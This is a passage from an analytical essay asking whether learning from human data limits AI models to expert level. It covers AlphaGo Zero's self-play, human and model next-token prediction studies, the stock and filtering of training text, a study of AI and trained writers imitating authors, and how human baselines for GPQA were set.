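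A better network improves the next search, and the improved search gives the network better play to copy. The network is still an imitator in a sense, but it imitates a slightly stronger player that improves along with it, which a fixed collection of human games can't provide.

To compare the two kinds of training, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on human amateur games from KGS. They tested both networks on records of professional games.

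| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Predicting experts' moves is therefore a different skill from playing well, and past some point a player can improve at one while remaining worse at the other.

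The figures in the error column are harder to compare. To avoid overfitting, the researchers gave winner prediction only 1% of its normal weight when training on human games, so the networks were not trained equally for that task. The manuscript's main text also says that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the tabulated errors show the reverse.

AlphaGo Zero also discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that had been unknown. It learned some human techniques in an unusual order. Beginners learn ladders, a capturing pattern, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

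These results don't show that learning from people does lasting harm. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began with training on human games, and it still surpassed human play, beating top professionals 60–0 online. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also relied on hand-written features, so the human games may not be why it lost. The final ratings were 5,185 for Zero, 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol.

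Search accounts for much of that strength. Without any lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, about 1,500 points above the imitation network of 2016. Better data can't explain the whole gap, because the newer network also had a better design. When the researchers trained different designs on the same self-play games and let each use search, two design changes each added about 600 points.

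### From board games to open-ended text

AlphaGo Zero's training requires the exact rules of Go. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that would need to be replaced to apply the method to another game, including the legal moves, the position that follows each move and the way to score a finished game. With this knowledge, a program can play millions of games and determine who won each. No comparable simulator exists for writing a legal opinion or a biography, and nobody can score either by applying a rule. Reinforcement learning in language models can use automatic checks for some tasks, such as formal proofs, but we can't infer from the Go results how much it will improve performance on tasks without such checks.

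ChessFormer is closer to ordinary pretraining, since it learns only to continue records of human games. Its results still may not carry over to text, because the probability of an answer can be divided among different wordings, while each chess move has a single standard notation.

Text also has advantages over chess records. ChessFormer's data contain only moves and results, whereas people also write down explanations, measurements and corrections of each other's mistakes. A model might learn more from these than it could from a vote over moves. The size of ChessFormer's gain is therefore a poor guide to the gain for language models, which could be larger or smaller.

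A closer test would be to train a language model only on text by people of known, limited ability, then give it the same tasks. Researchers could try this with programming contests, where contestants have ratings, as chess players do. They could train a model only on solutions by contestants rated below a cap, then run its programs against the contest's own tests. The tasks would still have clear right answers, but the model would have to write something much longer than a chess move.

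## How well people and models predict the next word

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. People can attempt the same task, so researchers can compare people and models without an exam or an expert grader. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a text to estimate how predictable English is. Scheibner (2025) notes in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers train language models to get better at essentially this guessing game.

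### Guessing the next token

The most direct comparison of people and models, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), is now dated. The models it tested are tiny by today's standards, the largest being GPT-3. It reports two experiments on OpenWebText, a public collection of text from web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality, and they earned $30 an hour. On a website, each player worked through a random passage, entering the token they thought most likely to come next and then seeing the correct one before moving on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of guesses that were correct.

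On average, the players guessed 29% of tokens correctly, while GPT-3 guessed 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

The format put people at a disadvantage because tokens often split words in ways the players had never studied. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They aren't sure how much of this was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare proper names, which models predict better than people do.

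The models may also have seen the test passages in training. Shlegeris and colleagues checked this on a different collection of text, where they knew which passages three of the models had trained on. Those models' accuracy on seen and unseen passages differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so memorisation probably explains little of the models' lead.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

Perplexity, unlike top-1 accuracy, takes into account how confident a predictor was. It equals 2 to the power L, where L is the average training penalty per token in bits. Lower perplexity is better. A predictor that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

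A model's perplexity is easy to calculate, but nobody can state probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. The second experiment therefore asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Let h(y) be the probability a person gives to the correct token y, and let r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y) be how many times likelier the person considers some other token x. Then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. Suppose the correct word is "tea", and a player thinks "coffee" twice as likely, "milk" half as likely and everything else impossible. The ratios add up to 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the player's probability for "tea" is 1/3.5, or about 29%.

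The full sum would take around 50,000 comparisons for each prompt. Shlegeris and colleagues instead drew about ten alternatives per prompt from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for how often that model would propose each token. Players could have gamed this by working out which token came from a model. The scoring rule removed the incentive, since players scored best by stating the odds they would have given before knowing where the tokens came from.

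In all, 54 people took part and the researchers collected 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 prompts. Each answer had to be one of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. The researchers applied the same method to GPT-2 models and also rounded those models' answers to the 11 options. People again did worse. (The abstract names GPT-2-large among the winners, though the perplexity experiment as described used the small and medium versions.)

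This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and a person may know which of two words is likelier without knowing whether to say 80% or 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that human perplexity was probably high partly because the players were poor at estimating probabilities. The method also errs in the other direction, underestimating everyone's perplexity when there are few comparisons. In a check with about 40 comparisons per prompt, it was off by up to half a bit.

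The claims became more modest between the blog post and the peer-reviewed paper. The blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. The paper instead compares people with GPT-2 small. It says some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger models.

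### Better players and newer models

Nobody trains for years to predict tokens, as AlphaGo's professional opponents did to play Go. People's performance after five hours of practice is therefore weak evidence of how good they could become.

Shannon's results leave some room for better human performance. He estimated the uncertainty of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which the blog post converts to a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token. His subjects were his wife, Mary Shannon, and the engineer Barnard Oliver, who may have been more able or better practised than the players in 2022. The range runs from better than GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and had a perplexity of about 12 in the check on unseen passages, to worse than GPT-Neo-125M, at about 29. But the texts were different, and Shannon was using people to approximate an ideal predictor so that he could put bounds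 on the uncertainty of English itself. A later estimate by Cover and King, cited in *LLMZip* (2023), was 1.3 bits per character, at the top of Shannon's range.

The often-quoted claim that people have a perplexity of 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, is poorly supported. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a study in which people rated how human-like sentences looked. The researchers in that study fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond the data to estimate human perplexity.

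The first experiment's accuracy figure for people has held up better. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), people predicted each word of a podcast story, so strange tokens weren't a problem. Their average accuracy was 28%, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 scored 36% on the same story, according to Shlegeris and colleagues.

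Comparisons of such percentages across different texts mean little. In *Neural Tracking of Speech Acoustics in Noise Is Coupled with Lexical Predictability*, GPT-4's top guess was right for only 31% of words in a set of stories, lower than GPT-2's score on the podcast. The texts and the methods of obtaining a guess differed, and no people guessed the same words as GPT-4.

The closest thing to a repetition with newer models comes from research on reading. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use models' probabilities to explain how long readers spend on each word. Oh and Linzen (2026) write in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models that predicted text better at first also explained reading times better, but that from around 2022 further gains in prediction made the fit worse, because the models found words predictable that readers did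 not. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that GPT-2 small fitted readers better than either simpler models or the more powerful GPT-J and GPT-3.

Reading times are indirect evidence, since participants in these studies weren't trying to predict the next word. But reading times support the same conclusion as the 2022 experiments, and they come from ordinary reading, which people practise all their lives. A trained human team would probably not beat a current frontier model at predicting the next word in random web text.

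Models passed ordinary people at predicting the next word, the task they are pretrained on, years ago and kept improving. In the check for memorised text, accuracy on unseen passages rose from 48% with 125 million weights to 55% with 1.3 billion and 58% with 6 billion. If training on human text made models level off at human skill in predicting it, these scores should not have been so far above the 29% that people scored.

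The people in these experiments were readers, though. The ceiling argument compares a model with the expert who wrote the text, and that expert didn't have to guess the next word.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky builds on this difference between readers and writers in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting all the text on the internet can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had, because a predictor may need abilities that the writer did not need.

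Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Somebody can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8633 first, and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have a few hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known practical method can recover them from their product.

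Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well requires predicting the outcome of the experiment, while the writers only had to look at their data. People also take days to polish a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time as it reads. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Someone who can foresee exactly which errors a person will make in a calculation probably understands the calculation better than that person does.

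This refutes the version of the ceiling argument in which pretraining stops rewarding improvement at the human level, but it doesn't show that any model gets past that level. Yudkowsky himself expects GPT models to fail on primes of any significant size. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that although perfect prediction would take far more than human ability, larger versions of current models may never come close to predicting perfectly.

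The size of the reward also matters, because training can reward a superhuman skill in principle but do so too weakly to push a model much towards learning it. If learning to factor reduced a model's penalty by 10 bits on one token in every million, its average penalty would fall by 0.00001 bits. Going from GPT-Neo-1.3B to GPT-J lowered the average by about half a bit, on text where hardly any token depends on factoring.

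### How a model can win without reasoning well

GPT-2 is the clearest evidence that skill at predicting text doesn't imply general ability, because it predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Much of the prediction score depends on guessing sentence structure and word choice, which the blog post calls useless for most applications.

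Memory also accounts for much of the models' lead. Oh and Linzen use the example of a sentence saying that Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo. A reader who doesn't know this fact can't work out the last word by reasoning. By their figures, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also store idioms and stock phrases from many dialects, sometimes after only a few exposures.

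Models have a similar advantage within a single document, because they still have every page available when a person reading a long novel has forgotten the minor characters' names. When a passage repeats, models can give the repeated words probabilities near one. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) shows that people predict those words much less well.

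Training on the next token can even teach a model to avoid the hard part of a problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a simple route-finding task to show this. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The model gets a shuffled list of the links and must write out the right path. Tracing the links backwards from the goal solves the task.

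During training, however, the model is given the correct path up to the step it is predicting. Every step after the first is easy, because the model can look up the one link that leads onward from the previous point. Only the first step requires looking ahead to the goal. Once the model has learned this lookup shortcut, training on the later steps no longer helps it learn how to choose the first. Models of two different designs failed the task in this way.

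Suppose there are five paths with five steps each. A model that picks the first step at random and then relies on the shortcut predicts 84% of the steps correctly when it is shown the correct steps so far. When it has to write the whole route itself, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. A model can therefore score well on prediction without being able to choose the right path, which is the one ability the task requires. The task is artificial, and training the model to predict several tokens at once solved it in some settings, so the failure is a weakness of one training method more than a limit set by human data.

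Even a model that learned everything prediction rewards would still produce the text it predicts the author would write. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who is cleverer than her character but reproduces the character's mistakes because the part requires them. A better predictor of medical writing from 1975 would more reliably repeat the mistake of attributing ulcers to stress, even at a low sampling temperature.

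For the primes and the results sections, however, the best prediction is the true answer, whatever experts believe, as it is for the observation records in Cunningham's Venus example. How far pretraining can take a model beyond expert performance therefore depends partly on how much of its training text records facts of this kind.

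## How much expert writing there is, and whether its scarcity limits models

People who say that models are short of human data may mean that text of every kind is running out, that expert text is too small a share of what exists, or that experts have never written down much of what they know.

### The total stock of text

The newest detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text several times.

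In the full paper, first posted in 2022 and later revised, Villalobos and colleagues start by estimating that Google's index holds around 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is some 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, from a simulation that includes the uncertainties, is 510 trillion. They judge that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed, and that training on the same text repeatedly is worth as much as having three to five times more text. Multiplying the median by 20% and then by four gives about 400 trillion tokens, close to the published figure.

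The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. In *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, Epoch AI keeps the same range for the stock but says developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. Epoch AI expects images, video and machine-generated text to fill the gap.

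A shortage of this kind could cause a plateau. In a simplified model by Villalobos and colleagues, developers with a fixed 300 trillion tokens can keep improving their systems by making them larger, but the gains eventually flatten. However, nothing links the level at which they flatten to expert performance. If people had written a tenth as much, language models would, by the same reasoning, plateau at a lower level, even though experts would be just as good as they are now.

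### What quality filters keep

The estimates above don't sort text by how much its author knew. The nearest available measure is the share of web text that passes the filters developers use to choose training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five such filters to a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
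|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| Recognisably English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: these rules and similar ones together | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb without duplicates, then a quality score | 2.1% |

According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025), the DCLM quality score comes from a small program that learns to recognise text resembling its examples of good writing. The examples are a collection of instructions with answers and posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of the pages left after earlier filtering. A research paper that only a few specialists can follow might score badly, so the 2.1% should not be read as the share of expert writing.

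Another popular filter selects for educational value. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a language model graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a classifier built from those grades then scored a 15-trillion-token collection. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. The share of text that counts as good therefore depends heavily on the threshold developers choose, since lowering it by one grade roughly quadruples the amount kept. *FLUX* (2026) points out that filters that score whole pages also discard good passages on bad pages. An expert's answer in a cluttered forum thread can be lost this way.

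Filtering helps at the scales where researchers usually test it. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample. Models trained on the FineWeb educational selection needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU exam score of models trained on a rival data set.

The gains can be larger for a single subject. By Essential AI's count, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. Its researchers took a model with 2.3 billion weights that had already trained on 320 billion tokens of filtered web text, and trained it on another 80 billion tokens. The model solved 4.8% of a set of school-level word problems when the added tokens were more of the same general text, and 26.4% when they came from FineMath, a selection of mathematical web pages. On a harder set of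 competition problems, the scores were 4.4% and 11.7%.

These scores are far below expert level, so the experiment can't show where mathematical text stops helping. It does show that text on a subject can be a small share of the web and still be plentiful. The FineMath selection holds 32 billion tokens, or very roughly 26 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 600 years to finish it. Mathematicians become experts after reading a tiny fraction of that. If a model trained on all of it is still poor at mathematics, the way it learns is at least as likely a cause as the supply of text.

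Mohri and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the share of expert writing in the training data matters less as computing power grows. They trained models of many sizes on 670 million unfiltered tokens and on five filtered versions of that text, then measured how well the models predicted cleaner text. Models with 15 million weights generally did better when trained on filtered data. Given enough passes over the data, models with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Adding documents with shuffled words improved the results further in most cases. The researchers suspect that larger models can tell such junk apart from ordinary text and still learn from it which words tend to appear together.

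This result calls for caution, partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so the test partly compared a tiny data set with a much larger one. The researchers also estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filter might start to help at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, ten times the largest run that Epoch AI projects for 2030, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for some years. But if the result holds at scale, poor writing adds computing time more than it limits what a model can eventually learn, and the question becomes how much good text exists on a subject in total.

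### Rare facts and popular mistakes

That total matters a great deal for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

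Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who answered with a background article in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also picked questions at each level of coverage, deleted every relevant document, and retrained a smaller model without them. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents, which is good evidence that those documents were responsible for the earlier accuracy. The document counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of the "relevant" documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

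Collecting more text of the same sort looked unpromising, because five separately assembled data sets covered much the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues also extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer them well, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM. The estimate assumes that only size changes, and BLOOM is now an old model. Letting a model look up a relevant document reduced the problem considerably, and current assistants can search the web.

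Scarcity of this kind keeps models below the specialist's level rather than at it. A local historian may remember a fact after reading it once in a parish register, while BLOOM often failed on facts that appeared in ten documents. The same model can still know more than any single person about well-covered subjects.

Repetition has the opposite effect when people repeat something false. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model they tried answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people write.

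According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model was only slightly better than its predecessor on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but improved greatly after training on human feedback, to about 60% on a multiple-choice version. That figure isn't comparable with the 58%, and newer models may have seen the published answers. The improvement still suggests that GPT-4 had learned many of the correct answers from its training text, but that pretraining alone hadn't taught it to prefer them.

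### Expertise that people never wrote down

A finished spreadsheet doesn't show how its author built it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, calls this a problem of data coverage. The web has plenty of finished financial models but few step-by-step records of an analyst building one and discarding assumptions along the way, and better filtering can't recover records that were never made.

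AI companies now pay people to make such records. Semafor reported in April 2024 that several of them were using data-labelling firms to recruit people with writing skills or expert knowledge. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has since paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, under the name Project Mercury. It also says that the data-labelling company Scale AI moved from crowdsourced work towards credentialed experts, and that the startup Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks for models. This spending shows what the companies think their models lack, but it is poor evidence of how much the purchased material helps.

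Much unwritten expertise may be easy enough to record. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Getting permission may be harder, since few firms want to give a supplier the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors. Because these recordings would capture only expert-level work, they could close a gap between models and professionals but wouldn't by themselves take a model past them.

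### Trained writers against models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly tests what a modest amount of expert text can do in creative writing. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the excerpt's content.

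GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the original passages that the excerpts were based on.

The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt or, when also shown the author's original passage, the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

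| Share of choices won by AI | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI text by the odds that they chose the human one. In a two-way choice those odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

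OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the AI's share of choices, so an odds ratio of 8.16, the figure for style among MFA readers after fine-tuning, means that they chose the AI's writing 74% of the time. The percentages in the fine-tuned column are the study's own, and those in the prompted column come from applying this formula to the study's odds ratios. MFA readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing quality by a fairly narrow margin, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52% to 63% of choices.

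Expert judges rated the prompted models well below trained writers, but a little more training on human text reversed that verdict. The added text was small compared with pretraining data. Each author's complete works came to between about 1 and 11 million tokens, estimated from the study's prices. Models trained on more text also did no better against the human writers than models trained on less. The prompted models' weakness therefore did not come from a limit on what a model can learn from human writing.

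It is less clear what the extra training did. GPT-4o may already have learned to write like these authors during pretraining, and fine-tuning may have undone the bland style it picked up when it was trained as a chat assistant. The study offers some support for this. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the expert readers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning but almost none of it afterwards. But a million tokens may also be enough to teach a style from scratch. Repeating the experiment with authors whose books the model had never seen would help to show which explanation is right.

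The result doesn't show that the model writes better than the authors it learned from, because it competed against gifted writers imitating those authors, not the authors themselves. The writers worked from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The model could beat them at imitating Han Kang and still write worse than she does. The excerpts were also short, and the researchers say that models of the time could not sustain the quality over thousands of words without human help.

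### Making better data than people have written

Forethought's essay accepts that human data can't help above a certain level, which it calls the human-quality ceiling. It defines this ceiling, vaguely by its own account, as the best material one could easily get from experts or from things people have built. Filtering removes text far below that level, and paying experts adds material close to it. Both draw on skill that people already have, and the essay says there is no such skill to draw on above human level.

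Forethought replies that models can produce better data themselves. A model can think for a long time about a problem, and developers can train the next version to reach the improved answer quickly. Models can also practise on tasks that can be checked automatically, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. Forethought concedes that this is harder than collecting what experts already know, and expects a one-time slowdown as models pass the ceiling. It doesn't expect the slowdown to compound, because the added difficulty is the same for every later step. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before.

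Existing data can probably still help models improve a little beyond expert level. Recorded measurements may contain patterns that no expert has noticed, and a model trained on imperfect data can sometimes produce better data. When ChessFormer was trained on weak players' games, the games it played at low temperature would have been better training data than the originals. But that gain disappeared when it was trained on the strongest of the three groups of players, which is roughly what we would expect from Forethought's argument as sources improve.

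There is good evidence that models can produce better data where a reliable check exists, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. For language models, *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, turned tens of millions of tokens of checkable human material into trillions of tokens of practice. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, and a year later Epoch AI still called the breadth of the benefits uncertain.

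Thinking longer is a weaker method when a model can't check its conclusions. A model trained on 1975 medical textbooks could have reasoned about ulcers for a year and still blamed stress, until someone gave it new evidence, such as a biopsy showing the bacterium that causes many ulcers.

The constant handicap is also an assumption. If checking became harder as the work improved, doubling the handicap at each step, improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would each take 12, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought is writing about AI research, where a company can test a new training method by running it. Historians and judges have no such test, so the argument applies less well to their work.

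In those fields, someone would have to judge the manufactured data, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality, and overall they preferred the prompted models' prose to the trained writers'. The MFA readers agreed with one another far more often and preferred the trained writers by nearly three to one. A developer who trained a model on generated prose that the general readers liked could have ended up with a model that the MFA readers thought was getting worse.

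## Exams compared with expert scores

Researchers don't have to choose a judge for an exam with an answer key, because each answer either matches the key or doesn't. To compare a model with experts, though, they need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. The result of the comparison can depend on who those people were and how hard they tried.

### How GPQA's makers built it

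GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a standard test for new frontier models. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues published it in November 2023.

*GPQA Diamond* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, includes this sample question: in which of four mitochondrial proteins is a mutation least likely to pass from a father to his children? The answer is the only one whose gene is in the mitochondria's own DNA, which children almost always inherit from their mothers.

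One of GPQA's makers describes the checking process in an NYU blog post. Each question went through four steps:

1. A specialist wrote it.
2. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it.
3. A third specialist tried the revised version.
4. Three skilled people from outside the field tried it, with unrestricted web access.

The specialists held PhDs or were working towards them, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Across all the questions collected, they chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The non-specialists did so 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on each question. This is good evidence that the questions require training in the field and that using a search engine is a poor substitute for it.

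Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To qualify, a question needed correct answers from both specialists, or from one if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three non-specialists also had to get it wrong.

### Four expert scores for one exam

Four different figures circulate as the expert score on GPQA.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
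|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists' accuracy on every question the makers collected |
| 74% | The same answers, adjusted for mistakes that the specialists admitted |
| 69.7% | PhD-level specialists whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 to answer Diamond questions |
| 81.2% | The original specialists' accuracy on Diamond |

The 74% figure estimates how many questions specialists would accept as sound; nobody scored 74%. Specialists scored 65%, and in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the question writer, they explained how they themselves had gone wrong. Adding a quarter of the remaining 35% to 65% gives about 74%. The adjustment therefore accounts for mistakes in the specialists' answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* incorrectly describes it as removing flawed questions.

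The 81.2% has a different problem, because the makers used the specialists' answers to choose the Diamond questions. Every one of those questions has two specialist answers, at least one of them right. If s is the share of questions that both specialists got right, their accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

An accuracy of 81.2% means s is about 62%. The score could not have been below 50%, however hard the questions were. OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is probably closer to what a new specialist would score, although OpenAI published little about who they were or how long they worked.

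More time might have raised any of these scores. The NYU post's rough budget allows 15 minutes for each specialist's check, at an average of nearly $100 an hour. The non-specialists spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. According to the post, the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. GPQA's baseline therefore comes from capable specialists working quickly, and the best people in each field might do considerably better.

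### Models pass the baseline

GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, becoming the first model to exceed the expert score of 81.2%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Models had passed the experts OpenAI recruited itself a few months earlier, when o1 scored about 78%. Stanford HAI puts the best result of 2025 at 93%.

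OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Independent testing by Artificial Analysis produced similar scores. Its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed Astra first in October 2026, with 96.3% at one reasoning setting and 96.1% at another. Epoch AI has also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference.

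These scores beat every version of the human baseline, but the size of the lead depends on which one is used. Artificial Analysis says PhD experts score 65% on Diamond, but that figure is for the unfiltered questions. Astra leads the 65% baseline by 31 points and the 81.2% baseline by 15.

Scores in Vals AI's table crowd near the top of the scale, not around 70% or 80%, where they should have clustered if human data held models at the expert level. Of the table's 138 models, 65 score above 81.2%, and 26 of those score above 90%. Only a few questions separate the models near the top. A score of 96% means eight misses out of 198, and chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two. The test is saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong systems apart. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models for this reason, and Artificial Analysis now lists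 it among its legacy evaluations.

Reinforcement learning, which developers usually use to train models to reason at length, may well be how some models passed the experts. Vals AI gives xAI's Grok 4 Fast a score of 85.4% for its reasoning version and 62.1% for its non-reasoning version.

### How many of GPQA's own answers are wrong

The NYU post says that some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes. Two specialists can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, so the post puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, with a guess near the top of that range.

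A question with a mistake in it can still be usable. One quantum computing question misuses a technical term and gets a coefficient wrong, but a physicist who contacted the author could still work out which option was correct. The post argues that once a model's score passes the share of sound questions, further gains mostly mean it is getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

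If a quarter of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 75%. The best models now agree with the key 96% of the time, so either few of its answers are wrong or the models reproduce the wrong ones, because they predict what the question writer would answer or were trained on the key.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for possible errors in answer keys by finding questions on which weaker models answer almost at random while stronger ones converge on an option that the key marks as wrong. It flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA questions it analysed, or 3.6%. If the key were wrong on all six, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score about 96%, roughly the same as the best models. But the paper treats GPQA's key as correct, and notes that the question writers designed the wrong options to look plausible.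 The wrong options on those six questions could simply be misleading strong models. The method would also miss any error that the models share with the key.

### Breadth can beat specialists without matching them

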